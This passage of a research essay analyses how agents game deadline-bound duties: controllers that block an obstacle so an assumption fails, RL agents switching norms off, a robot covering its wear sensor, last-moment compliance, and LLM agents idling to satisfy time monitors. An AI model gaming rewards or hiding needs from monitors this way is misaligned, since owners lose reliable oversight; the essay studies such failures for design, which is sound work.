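Here r is a request and g is a grant. The assumptions are that requests keep coming forever and that the environment never repeats a request before receiving a grant. Suppose the system never grants anything. After the first request, the environment is not allowed to send another, so requests stop and the first assumption fails. The system then satisfies the formula without granting any request.

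Under the standard formula, this outcome ranks no lower than full success. Bloem and colleagues contrast this ranking with the preferences of a designer who wants the system and its environment to work together. In the table, only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| Outcome | Standard formula | Cooperative preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 1 |
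| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 0 |

The two disagree most in the bottom row, which also covers controllers that did nothing to make the assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When too many arrive, the formula is satisfied whatever the system does next, so the system may stop serving planes altogether.

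One remedy treats safety requirements separately, so that the system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the strategy above, because withholding the first grant breaks "grant at the next step" before the environment has broken any assumption. But if the designer weakens the guarantee to "grant eventually", the strategy works again, because no step breaks that guarantee. A controller can thus combine indefinite postponement with a failed assumption, each of which makes the other harder to detect.

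A stricter remedy, which Bloem and colleagues take from D'Ippolito and colleagues, is that the system must never prevent the environment from fulfilling the assumptions made about it. One way to ensure this is to use only assumptions the environment can fulfil whatever the system does, but this excludes many reasonable assumptions. Other methods give the environment its own goals and look for strategies that suit both it and the system. Bloem and colleagues conclude that no existing approach is both correct and cooperative and also does its best when an assumption fails or success isn't certain.

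Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show that ordinary tools produce such controllers. They put a robot and a moving obstacle, which is another robot, in a maze of six cells. The robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. They assume that the obstacle keeps returning to the lower left and upper right. Both must pass through the same two middle cells.

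A synthesis tool called slugs produced a controller that waits for the obstacle to move up, enters the lower left corner and stays there forever. This prevents the obstacle from returning to that corner, so the assumption about the obstacle fails and the robot no longer has to go anywhere. If the obstacle is slow to start moving, the robot parks in the middle passage instead, with the same effect.

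Majumdar and colleagues also require the controller to be "non-conflicting", meaning that after any finite stretch of behaviour, the environment can still fulfil its assumptions. With this requirement, the robot waits until the obstacle has reached the upper right corner, then moves to its own goal. The new algorithm took longer than the standard one on their maze tests, but in theory both running times grow with the square of the number of states.

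The requirement has the form AG EF, which was too weak to ensure that the brakes were inspected. It is more useful here because the environment will fulfil its assumptions unless the robot prevents it. In the warehouse, a non-conflicting robot could not refuse every heavy load if the owner had specified that heavy loads keep coming.

However, the environment may be less flexible in practice than in the model. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must recharge its battery in the lower left corner before it can go to the upper right. A robot that leaves only the upper right open to the obstacle is non-conflicting in the model but still blocks the obstacle in practice.

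### Learning to switch a norm off

A learning agent can discover such escapes by trial and error. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (University of Luxembourg), Alcaraz (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent brings about circumstances in which a norm does not apply, and then does what the norm would have forbidden. Alcaraz compares this to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks. In an example from earlier research, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts unless it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

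Alcaraz's definition starts from an agent that acts against a norm while an exception has switched the norm off. The agent has two possible excuses. One is that something external switched the norm off and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The other is that the agent switched the norm off while pursuing another goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that other goal otherwise. The written definition requires both excuses, but in the test cases either is enough.

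To apply this, the agent has to know when it is responsible for an exception. It learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to the norm being switched off, and it is responsible if it picks an action when another would have made this less likely. The estimate uses the worst value along a path, not the sum. Once a norm is off, it stays off at every later step, so a sum would make the agent seem more responsible just for taking a longer path.

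Alcaraz tests three methods, each of which ranks the agent's aims and considers a lower one only to break ties among the higher ones:

- **Lex** first minimizes violations, then minimizes acts against norms that the agent itself switched off, and then maximizes reward.
- **Lex-C** also tries to reach the designer's goals, and prefers the most compliant route to them, before it considers reward.
- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but excuses the agent if it switched the norm off on a compliant path to a legitimate goal.

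The six test environments place a car, an energy manager and a tram in two situations each. The car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. The energy manager may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The tram may break the speed limit only if it is late. The table shows which methods found the behaviour that Alcaraz considers correct.

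| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blocked road, long detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cheap energy to buy and store | draw the optimal amount and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with neighbours who need energy | leave them some, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
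| Tram could wait to pick up more passengers | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, at a stop where serving more passengers is a goal | wait, keep to the speed limit, and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex fails on the detour because the agent did not block the road, so driving on the pavement doesn't count against it. Lex-C fails to buy energy after sharing some because it cannot tell whether an agent drew less in order to share or to buy. Alcaraz accepts that some people would prefer the stricter behaviour in that case and suggests Lex-C for them.

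These results show that the methods satisfy the definition, but not that they would work in a real warehouse. Each environment has only a handful of states and no randomness, and Alcaraz built them around the definition's distinctions. The comparison also lacks an agent that first minimizes violations and then maximizes reward, with no objective in between. That agent would have the strongest incentive to avoid norms. The reward-only agent often has no need to avoid them, and in three of its five failures it breaks the norm instead. Alcaraz also notes that two agents could switch off each other's norms, which a test of individual responsibility would miss.

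### When avoiding the trigger is legitimate

Someone who never borrows a library book never has to return one. The library has no complaint, because it still has the book and needs it back only if somebody borrows it.

A brake warning is different because the need for an inspection comes from wear, which the warning only signals. If the robot covers its wear sensor, the warnings stop but the wear continues. Hospitals did something similar when they held patients in ambulances outside so that the clock on a waiting-time target would not start. A robot that brakes gently also gets fewer warnings, but by reducing the wear, which its owner should welcome.

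Alcaraz's test of responsibility doesn't distinguish between these two robots, because each chose an action that made the duty to inspect less likely to apply. If the owner counted the absence of a warning as an exception, Lex would discourage gentle braking as well as covering the sensor.

To tell them apart, the designer has to represent the need as a condition of its own, separate from the trigger, and then check how the two are connected. For the brakes, the check could be:

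AG(worn → AF^≤5 β)

This means that whenever the brakes are worn, a warning follows within five steps, whatever the robot does. If this property holds, the robot can avoid warnings for good only by avoiding wear. If the robot can cover its sensor, the check fails, and the model checker returns a run in which the robot covers it. The same check would catch someone who takes a library book without checking it out, which avoids the borrower's duty to return it but still leaves the library without the book.

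The agent's motive is a less reliable guide. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with walking a dog during lockdown if the owner would have adopted the dog anyway. People can lie about their motives, but the designer of a learning agent can test for them. The designer could retrain the robot with a rule that requires inspections whether or not there is a warning, and see whether it still covers its sensor. If it stops, it was probably covering the sensor to avoid inspections. But if a robot never receives a warning because its sensor broke by accident, it has no bad motive, and its brakes are just as dangerous.

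Sometimes the owner can't observe the need directly, for example if only an inspection reveals how worn the brakes are. The owner can then forbid the robot to touch the sensor and use a monitor to detect violations. The owner can also require an inspection within 30 steps of any warning and at least once in any 500 steps. The 500-step limit sometimes makes a careful robot inspect brakes that are still sound, but it limits how long a broken or covered sensor can go unnoticed.

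## Why a reward maximizer waits until the last moment

Suppose the owner has closed the loopholes above. A brake warning starts a 30-step clock, the robot can't stop the clock or suppress the warning, and the penalty for skipping the inspection is prohibitive. The robot will then inspect, and it can choose only when. Step 30 is the last moment at which an inspection counts.

### What a step of delay is worth

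As before, the robot loses 10γᵗ of reward if it inspects t steps after the warning. With γ = 0.99, it loses 10 if it inspects immediately, 9.04 after 10 steps, 8.18 after 20 and 7.40 after 30. Nothing in the reward favors inspecting earlier, so the robot waits until the 30-step deadline after every warning. If the owner chose 30 steps as an outer limit and expected a typical delay of about five, the robot drives on suspect brakes for about six times as long as the owner expected.

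The robot gains only 2.60 by waiting, about a quarter of what it earns in one step. But an optimal policy maximizes reward, so the robot would wait even if it gained only a millionth.

The owner could try to remove the incentive to wait by removing the discount. With γ = 1, a robot on a 100-step shift hauls for 99 steps and inspects for one, earning 990 whichever permitted step it picks for the inspection. Its choice may then depend on which of the tied actions the software lists first. If that is hauling, the robot hauls until step 30, when only an inspection avoids the penalty.

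Other features of the robot's situation can have the same effect as the discount. If the robot has a 1% chance at each step of moving to another warehouse, where the duty no longer applies, its expected loss from an inspection planned for step t is again 10 × 0.99ᵗ.

### When waiting is too risky

Waiting is less attractive if the robot might lose the chance to inspect. Let c be the reward the robot gives up by inspecting (here 10), and let h be the chance that, if the robot waits one step, inspection becomes impossible before the next step, for example because the bay closes for good. The robot can then no longer avoid the penalty. Let P′ be the value of that penalty at the next step.

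If the robot inspects now, it loses c. If it waits one step and then inspects if it still can, its expected loss is γ[(1 − h)c + hP′]. Waiting pays when this is less than c, which simplifies to:

h(P′ − c) < c(1 − γ)/γ

The left side is the expected extra loss from being unable to inspect, and the right side is the gain from delaying by one step. For c = 10, γ = 0.99 and P′ = 100, the right side is about 0.101, so the threshold for h is about 0.0011, or one closure in roughly 890 steps. The robot inspects at once if closures are more frequent than this and waits if they are rarer. Because the comparison comes out the same way at every step, a robot that waits will keep waiting until step 30.

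A higher penalty lowers the threshold. With P′ = 1,000, waiting is worthwhile only if the bay closes less than once in about 9,800 steps. A later penalty raises the threshold. If the robot incurs the penalty of 100 only when the deadline has passed, at step 31, then at step 0 the discount reduces P′ to 74 and the threshold is about 0.0016. With h = 0.0013, the robot would wait at first and inspect at step 17, when the approaching penalty starts to outweigh the gain from waiting.

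A robot can apply this rule perfectly and still miss deadlines. Suppose h is 0.001 and the penalty of 100 follows immediately. Waiting until step 30 is then optimal, with an expected loss of 9.72 instead of 10, but the bay has about a 3% chance of closing first. The robot accepts about three missed inspections in every 100 warnings for an average gain of 0.28 per warning. If a missed inspection does more harm than a penalty of 100 reflects, the owner has set the penalty too low.

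The robot does much worse if it underestimates h. Suppose it still estimates h at 0.001 but the true value is 0.01. It waits as before, expecting to miss 3% of its deadlines, but it misses 26%. Its expected loss is about 28, so it risks an extra loss of 18 for an expected gain of 0.28. Such errors are easy to make with rare events. If the bay has a 1% chance of closing at each step, there is a 37% chance that it stays open for the first 100 steps, and a robot that relied on its own records would then estimate h at zero.

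Temporary obstacles cause the same problem. Suppose the bay never closes but has a 50% chance of being occupied at each step, and a penalty of 100 applies at step 31. A robot that assumes the bay is always free arrives at step 30 and misses half its deadlines. A robot that knows how busy the bay is starts trying at step 22 and takes the first free step, so it misses only about one deadline in 500. Both robots maximize the same reward, but they have different estimates of how late they can safely start.

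### Several duties due at the same step

Now suppose the robot must inspect its brakes, wheels and steering by step 30, and each inspection needs its own step. If the robot plans each inspection separately, it schedules all three for step 30. Each plan would work alone, but the robot can do only one inspection at step 30, so it misses the other two deadlines. With a penalty of 100 at step 31 for each missed inspection, it loses about 154. It would have lost 22.4 by inspecting at steps 28, 29 and 30, or 29.7 by inspecting at steps 0, 1 and 2.

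A scheduler can detect this conflict in advance. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, present N-2APL, a programming language for agents that weigh their own goals against obligations with deadlines and sanctions. For a set of plans to be feasible, every plan must satisfy this inequality:

next start time + total time needed − time already spent ≤ deadline

Plans that need the agent's undivided attention also must not overlap. Step 30 ends at time 31, so each of the three inspection plans satisfies the inequality (30 + 1 − 0 ≤ 31), but the set is infeasible because the plans overlap.

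The N-2APL scheduler considers plans in order of priority and adds a plan only if that plan and all those already scheduled can still meet their deadlines. It runs plans that need undivided attention in deadline order, back to back from the current moment, so an agent with only these three duties would inspect at steps 0, 1 and 2. The agent has no reason to wait, because its priorities only rank goals and sanctions and don't reward it for hauling longer first. A deadline therefore leads to last-moment compliance only when a reward makes delay worthwhile or the software happens to break a tie in favour of delay.

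The feasibility check requires knowing in advance how long each plan takes. Choosing the best set of plans is NP-complete if several small sanctions can add up to more than a large one, even when all the plans have the same deadline. Alechina and colleagues avoid this by assuming that one higher-priority sanction always outweighs any number of lower ones, and by accepting some schedules that are not the best. For example, the scheduler may keep one plan that blocks two others of equal priority. In return, the scheduler's running time grows only with the square of the number of plans.

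A robot can't find a conflict with other robots this way. Suppose ten robots share one bay, receive warnings at the same time and all plan to inspect at step 30. Each robot's own schedule is feasible, but nine of them miss the deadline. The bay is empty from step 0 to step 29, so a robot that estimates the risk from those steps wrongly concludes that there is none.

### Getting the robot to act sooner

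The simplest repair is an earlier internal deadline. If the owner moves the deadline and its penalty to step 20, the robot waits until step 20 and has ten steps in reserve in case the bay is busy. The penalty has to move too, because a robot that learns there is no penalty until step 30 will treat step 30 as the real deadline. An internal deadline helps less with permanent closures. With h = 0.01, the bay closes before step 20 in 18% of cases, compared with 26% for step 30.

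The owner can instead penalize the robot for every step that ends with the duty still pending. Waiting one step gains the robot c − γc = c(1 − γ), which is 0.1 here. A penalty above 0.1 therefore makes acting at once optimal, while under a penalty below 0.1 the robot still waits until step 30, because each step of waiting gains it a little. Without discounting, the robot is indifferent to when it acts, so any positive penalty makes acting at once optimal. The penalty also works for "inspect eventually", which has no deadline to move.

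A small charge still lets the robot wait for a good reason. If the robot is carrying an urgent load, it might lose 50 by inspecting now but only 10 by inspecting at the next step. Delivering the load first then saves it about 40, so a charge of 0.11 does not stop it from waiting.

Another approach is to measure slack, the time left before the deadline when the robot acts. The formula F^≤30 ρ is true whether the robot inspects at step 3 or at step 30. Signal temporal logic, which engineers use for continuous quantities such as speed and temperature, adds numerical measures of how robustly a run satisfies a formula. One of them, time robustness, is how far the run could shift in time before the formula's truth value changed. An inspection at step 12 could come 18 steps later and still count, so its time robustness against delay is 18. At step 30 it is 0. Some definitions calculate time robustness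 from the parts of the formula instead of shifting the whole run. Because ρ lasts only one step, they give 0 for a one-step inspection at any permitted step, so they can't distinguish early inspections from late ones.

An owner who logs slack can easily spot a robot that always finishes with none. Requiring a slack of at least 10 is the same as moving the deadline to step 20. The owner can also give a bonus of w for each step of slack, which adds w(30 − t) to the reward for an inspection at step t. Without discounting, this equals a fixed reward of 30w minus a penalty of w for each step the inspection is pending.

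The fixed payment matters because all these repairs change how much the robot gains or loses from a warning. The table assumes no risk and a bay that is always free.

| Repair | When the robot inspects | Effect of a warning on its return |
|---|---|---|
| None | step 30 | −7.40 |
| Internal deadline at step 20 | step 20 | −8.18 |
| Charge of 0.11 per pending step | step 0 | −10.00 |
| Bonus of 0.1 per step of slack | step 0 | −7.00 |
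| Bonus of 0.4 per step of slack | step 0 | +2.00 |

The internal deadline and the charge both strengthen the robot's motive to avoid the trigger. Without a repair, it would give up at most 7.40 to prevent a warning, and with the charge it would give up 10. A larger charge strengthens this motive further whenever the robot can't act at once. At 5 per step, a warning that arrives when the bay is occupied for ten steps lowers the return by about 57, which gives the robot a strong reason to cover the wear sensor. The owner should keep the charge only slightly above the threshold and check separately that worn brakes always produce a warning.

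If a slack bonus is more than a third of a point per step, the fixed reward exceeds the 10 points the robot gives up to do an inspection. The robot then gains from every warning and has a reason to cause them, for example by braking harshly.

### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Public services have long experience with deadlines that carry penalties. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, study targets in English health care and define gaming as "reactive subversion", such as "hitting the target and missing the point". They describe two effects, both known from Soviet factories, that give managers a reason to stay close to a target:

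- Threshold effects: a uniform target gives those who do better than required a reason to let their performance slip to the standard, so results crowd around it.
- Ratchet effects: if next year's target depends on this year's results, managers avoid exceeding it by much.

Our robot's reward produces a threshold effect, which gives the robot one reason to wait. If the owner also shortened the limit whenever the robot inspected early, the robot would have a second reason to wait, known as the ratchet effect. Measures against one of these effects tend to worsen the other.

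From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in November 2010. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) report in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that managers who repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs, and that in 2011/12 a hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received per patient. Hospitals installed computer systems that alerted staff when a patient's wait reached a threshold such as three hours.

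The target applied to every hospital, and there were no systematic waiting-time data from before it began, so the economists could not compare hospitals with and without it. They used a bunching design instead. The distribution of waits has a very large spike at four hours. They estimated the distribution without the target and attributed the difference to the policy. To measure effects on treatment and deaths, they also had to assume that the patients whose waits staff shortened to meet the target were not a special group. They tested this on the patient characteristics they could observe and found little meaningful difference.

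A spike at the deadline could mean that staff hurried patients who would have waited longer, or that they let quick cases wait until near the limit. Gruber and colleagues estimate that waits fell by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients whom the policy affected. Those whose waits fell from over four hours to under four waited 59 minutes less on average. On these estimates, the target mainly shortened waits. The robot, by contrast, could always have inspected at step 0, so its spike at step 30 consists entirely of delay.

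The target also distorted treatment. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards instead of sending them home. The additional admissions used no significant ward resources, which suggests that many of them were made only to meet the target. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%.

Nevertheless, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients, and deaths within a year fell by 3%. To find the cause, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. When they grouped patients by how ill they were, the target's effect on admissions was similar across groups, but deaths fell more in the groups whose waits fell more. When they grouped patients by how crowded the wards were, the effect on admissions varied, but the reductions in waits and deaths stayed about the same. These results point to shorter waits, rather than changes in admissions,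 as the cause.

The four-hour target led some hospitals to hold patients in ambulances, according to Lean Blog's *NHS 4-Hour ER Targets* (2008), which relies on BBC reports. The blog also reports that the share of patients waiting more than four hours fell from about 23% to 5% within two years. Such figures exclude time spent in ambulances, so they probably overstate the improvement. Another target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Bevan and Hood cite a voter who complained to Prime Minister Tony Blair in 2005 that many practices responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

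Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, discusses a study by Jones and colleagues that used two years of complete official data from English emergency departments. Among admitted patients, waits much longer than four hours were associated with notably higher mortality. Black uses this finding to argue against plans to abolish the four-hour target. The finding supports a limit on long waits, but it does not show that four hours is the right limit.

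By then, hospitals were routinely missing the target. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* counts an average of 1.1 million waits a year of more than four hours between 2011/12 and 2015/16, while attendances rose from 21.5 to 22.9 million. England had not reached 95% since July 2015. A department that normally finishes just before the limit has little spare time when more patients arrive. An official review later proposed new standards, including one for the mean waiting time. Every minute counts towards a mean, as every step does under a pending-step charge, so a department would improve its figure by treating someone after one hour instead of three. But a mean can hide a few very long waits, which the four-hour limit was meant to prevent.

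### How language-model agents use time limits

Language models now work as agents on tasks with limits on time or the number of actions. Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what the models' training rewarded, so measurements can show when the models act but not whether an incentive like the robot's is the cause.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found behaviour close to last-moment compliance in small models. Their agents had a search tool and had to answer each question within eight actions. In some runs the tool returned only irrelevant text. The agents called 97–100% of these results useless, but most kept searching. When the prompt stated the budget, showed a counter and explained that failing to answer counted as wrong, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. With 16 actions, they typically answered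 on the sixteenth, made about twice as many searches and were no more accurate.

Searches carried no penalty in that experiment, so an agent that answered on the last action lost nothing by waiting. This resembles the case of γ = 1, where the specification doesn't favour any permitted step. But the small models also waited when the prompt set a penalty of 0.05 per search, against a value of 1 for a correct answer. That penalty works like a pending-step charge, except that the agents only read about it and had not learned from it. Only the largest open model that Zhang and colleagues tested, with 32 billion parameters, partly adjusted when it stopped based on the evidence.

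An internal deadline enforced by the software worked better. After the agent called five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. Agents under this rule answered at the same action whether they were allowed 8 actions or 16. All four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered more questions correctly than they did without help.

Larger models differ in how much of a time limit they use. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave agents long engineering tasks and varied the time limit by a factor of 128. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used essentially all the time at every limit, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 82–88% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60–75%. The score depends on the quality of the work, and each doubling of the limit added about 5 points for the two GPT models, so working up to the limit is not procrastination in this case.

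A stated limit can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never reaches it. *OWE-Bench* found that Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges when told it had eight hours instead of four, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Under the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. But GLM-5.3 spent the same amount of time on the aircraft task whether it had eight hours or sixteen. An owner who shortens a deadline to make an agent start sooner may therefore also get less thorough work.

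Many agents stop long before the deadline. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) analysed 665 runs on research-engineering tasks and 1,517 on software tasks. In research engineering, 66% of runs ended because the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of its time. In software, 77% ended before the 20-hour limit. Agents usually stopped right after handing in work, whether or not it had improved their score, and they checked the clock in only 10% of the research-engineering runs. Comparable runs that continued, with the same model on the same task, gained a further 4.8 points in research engineering and 7.2 in software.

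These tasks set a maximum time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead asked agents to work for a full stated period, which is closer to a maintenance duty. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. But an agent can fill the time without working, and a monitor that measured only running time would still count it as compliant. Among the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent finished and then put itself to sleep in 14, and re-checked earlier work in 74.

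To act at the last moment on purpose, an agent has to know how much time is left. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when they also saw the remaining time at every turn. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was on turns instead of minutes, so the timed negotiations failed because the agents could not track the clock. Training may help agents manage their time. In *Timely Machine* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning used a timing tool to finish more tasks on time when its time budget fell by a quarter.

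An agent that plans to start late also needs an accurate estimate of how long the work will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents for forecasts and compared them with how long the work took in separate runs without a time limit. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high, depending on the model. An agent that relied on them would usually start with time to spare but would start too late in the remaining cases.

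Agents seem to be worse at noticing that they are about to fail. *BAGEN* (2026) asked them whether they could still finish while they worked on puzzles with a limited budget. In runs that eventually failed, they still answered yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little budget was left to try another approach.

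## What happens after a missed deadline

An agent that waits until the last moment will sometimes miss its deadline, and some agents miss it on purpose because complying would lose them more. If step 30 passes without an inspection, the norm can deal with the robot in four ways:

- The duty lapses, as with the late wedding cake.
- The duty persists, as with the late invoice.
- A compensating duty, such as paying a fine, replaces or joins the original one.
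- Regimentation makes the violation impossible in the first place.

Governatori calls a duty perdurant if it stays in force after a violation and non-perdurant if the violation ends it. In the complaint-handling section of the Australian telecommunications code, all but 5 of the 90 achievement obligations are perdurant. For example, a supplier that fails to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days still has to acknowledge it.

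### When missing the deadline pays

Suppose the duty lapses at step 30 and the robot incurs a one-off penalty P if it has not inspected by then. Inspecting at step 30 loses it 10 and hauling instead loses it P, so it complies only when P exceeds 10. With a penalty of 9, the robot loses 1 less per warning by never inspecting, and the monitor reports a violation each time.

Penalties often arrive late. A penalty of 12 that falls 20 steps after the deadline is worth only 12 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 9.8 at the deadline, which is below the 10 needed to deter a violation, so the owner would have to raise it above about 12.2. In general, a penalty that falls d steps late and follows only a fraction q of violations has to exceed 10/(qγᵈ). If the owner reviews the logs 100 steps later and notices half of the missed inspections, the penalty has to exceed about 55. A robot that can keep postponing the review can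 bring the discounted value of any fixed penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

Agents written in N-2APL treat a missed deadline as final. Alechina and colleagues designed the language so that the scheduler drops any plan that would overrun its deadline, because the sanction will follow anyway. In their example, a reviewer must return a review before the conference notifies its authors or be blacklisted. If the review takes three hours and only two are left, the agent doesn't start it. Dropping the task makes sense for a wedding cake, but a review that arrives an hour late might still be useful, and a late brake inspection would be too.

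### When the duty persists

If the duty persists after a missed deadline, but the norm sets no second deadline and no further penalty, the robot has no more reason to comply at step 30 than if the duty lapsed. It still owes an inspection as well as the penalty, but from step 31 on it only has to inspect "eventually", so it can haul forever without another penalty. At step 30, it therefore compares the same two losses, 10 and P, although the owner's records will show that it still owes an inspection if it misses the deadline.

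Under the 2004 operator, O(ρ ≤ δ) stays true after a violation. But if δ is a clock deadline such as "it is step 30", δ never occurs again, so the robot's old duty becomes a void obligation.

The owner can solve the problem by repeating the deadline. Suppose the robot pays P at step 30 and again every 30 steps until it inspects. By skipping one deadline it only postpones the inspection, which saves it 10 − 10γ³⁰ ≈ 2.60. Any P above 2.60 therefore makes it inspect at step 30, whereas a one-off penalty would have to exceed 10. (A charge per pending step works in the same way, with a deadline at every step.)

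### When duties depend on the best available future

In the approaches described so far, whoever writes the norm decides whether the duty persists. Some logics instead derive an agent's duties from whatever would be best, so a duty persists only if fulfilling it late is still best. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) applies one such logic, the philosopher John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, to self-driving cars.

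The logic represents the future as a tree. Each complete branch, called a history, has a value representing how good it is for everyone involved. An action leaves some histories open and rules out others. It is optimal if no other action is better whatever the other agents do. An agent ought to ensure ρ if every optimal action guarantees ρ.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If they don't go today, it seems that they ought to go tomorrow. This suggests a general rule:

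O[F ρ] ∧ ¬[F ρ] ∧ X ∃[F ρ] → X O[F ρ]

Here [F ρ] means that the agent's current action guarantees ρ now or later, and ∃ means "on at least one history". Under the rule, if an agent ought to ensure F ρ and doesn't do so now, but still could at the next moment, then it still ought to do so at that moment.

The rule is invalid. The following tree reconstructs the counterexample for the robot, with values chosen for illustration.

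```
m1 ──┬── K1: inspect ──────────────────────────── h1: value 10
     │
     └── K2: haul ──── m2 ──┬── K3: keep hauling ── h2: value 5
                            │
                            └── K4: inspect late ── h3: value 3
```

At m1, K1 is optimal because 10 is more than 5 or 3, so the robot ought to ensure an inspection. If it hauls instead, it reaches m2, where it could still inspect. But K3 is now the better action, for instance because the technician has left and a robot inspecting alone would block the bay for hours. The robot therefore has no duty to inspect at m2.

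One bad action has freed the robot from its duty. A robot whose reward matched the values in the tree would never choose K2, but one rewarded only for hauling does, and from m2 onwards it is not breaking any duty.

Since the counterexample depends on a non-optimal action, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add the condition that the agent acts optimally, written a*. The duty then carries over if ρ is also impossible at the current moment:

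O[F ρ] ∧ a* ∧ ∀¬ρ → X O[F ρ]

This holds because the agent takes an optimal action, and every optimal action guarantees F ρ. Since ρ does not happen now, it must happen later on every history that remains open, and nothing the agent does afterwards can prevent it. The condition therefore preserves the robot's duty only in cases where the robot can no longer break it.

They also prove a rule for agents that have acted badly. Suppose the robot ought to inspect now or at the next moment, but makes sure not to inspect now. It still ought to inspect at the next moment if, whenever it can still inspect after such a failure, every optimal action guarantees that it will. In the tree, this condition would hold if the late inspection had a value above 5. So an owner who wants the duty to persist has to value a late inspection more than further hauling at every point where the robot might fail.

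*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a version of the logic that ranks actions by expected value, and adds strategic duties, which depend on the whole optimal policy. Ordinary duties still depend only on the optimal action at the current moment. Strategic duties help if the best plan is to haul first and inspect later. Hauling now doesn't guarantee an inspection, so the robot has no ordinary duty to ensure one, but it does have a strategic duty to do so. As long as the robot follows the plan, that duty lasts until it inspects, though it could still break the duty.

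In the counterexample, the robot has no strategic duty to inspect either, because once it is at m2, the optimal policy is to keep hauling.

The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts a policy until it meets a stated requirement, such as a drone avoiding a playground in at least 75% of its runs. An owner could use it to require an inspection even when inspecting isn't optimal. But the algorithm doesn't discount these probabilities, so an inspection after a million steps would fully satisfy "inspect eventually".

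### Compensation

Governatori and Antonino Rotolo represent compensation with a reparation chain, such as:

inspect by step 30 ⊗ pay 12 at step 60 ⊗ pay 16 at step 90

If the agent violates a duty in the chain, the next one comes into force, and fulfilling it compensates for the violation. In an example from Governatori, a restaurant with an alcohol licence must display it or else pay a fine. An agent is strongly compliant if it violates nothing, and weakly compliant if it has compensated for every violation. A compensation can also be violated and compensated for, so a robot that ignores the first two duties in the chain above and pays 16 at step 90 is weakly compliant.

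A maximizer would also do this. Discounted to step 30, inspecting loses 10, paying 12 at step 60 loses 8.88, and paying 16 at step 90 loses 8.75. Each amount would have to be at least 35% higher than the one before to make up for 30 steps of discounting. Governatori mentions a stricter definition, under which compensating for a missed compensation does not repair the original violation. The robot would then be non-compliant, but its behaviour wouldn't change unless some further loss followed.

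The duty to pay a penalty can have the same flaw as the duty it replaces. In Governatori and colleagues' general rule for sanctions, a violation creates a duty to accept the sanction from then on, with no deadline, so a robot can postpone its fine forever. They point out that legislators may need further deadlines to enforce sanctions, which leads to a "cascade" of obligations. Adding duties only moves the problem to the last one, so the cascade should end in a step that doesn't require the agent to act. In their positive-balance example, the bank blocks the account of a customer who breaks the duty. The robot's owner can likewise deduct the penalty directly.

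The deadline for a repair also has to be out of the agent's control. In an example from *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, anyone who drops litter in a plaza must pick it up before leaving or pay a fine. A litterer can avoid the fine without picking anything up by staying in the plaza.

### Breaking the same norm again

Many formalisms don't distinguish one missed deadline from ten. The violation specification F(β ∧ (¬ρ U δ)) is true of a run once the agent has missed one deadline, and later misses don't change its truth value. A permanent violation marker has the same defect.

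Suppose warnings keep coming, so that an inspection is due every 30 steps, and the owner imposes a penalty of 20 when the marker first turns on. The robot loses only 10 on each inspection, but it can take the penalty once and never inspect again. Discounted to the first deadline, a lifetime of inspections would lose it 10/(1 − γ³⁰) ≈ 38.4, so it takes the penalty. With γ = 0.999, the one-off penalty would have to exceed about 338 to prevent this, and without discounting no finite penalty would be enough.

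The next table gives the penalty above which the robot inspects on time. All rows except the last concern a single inspection.

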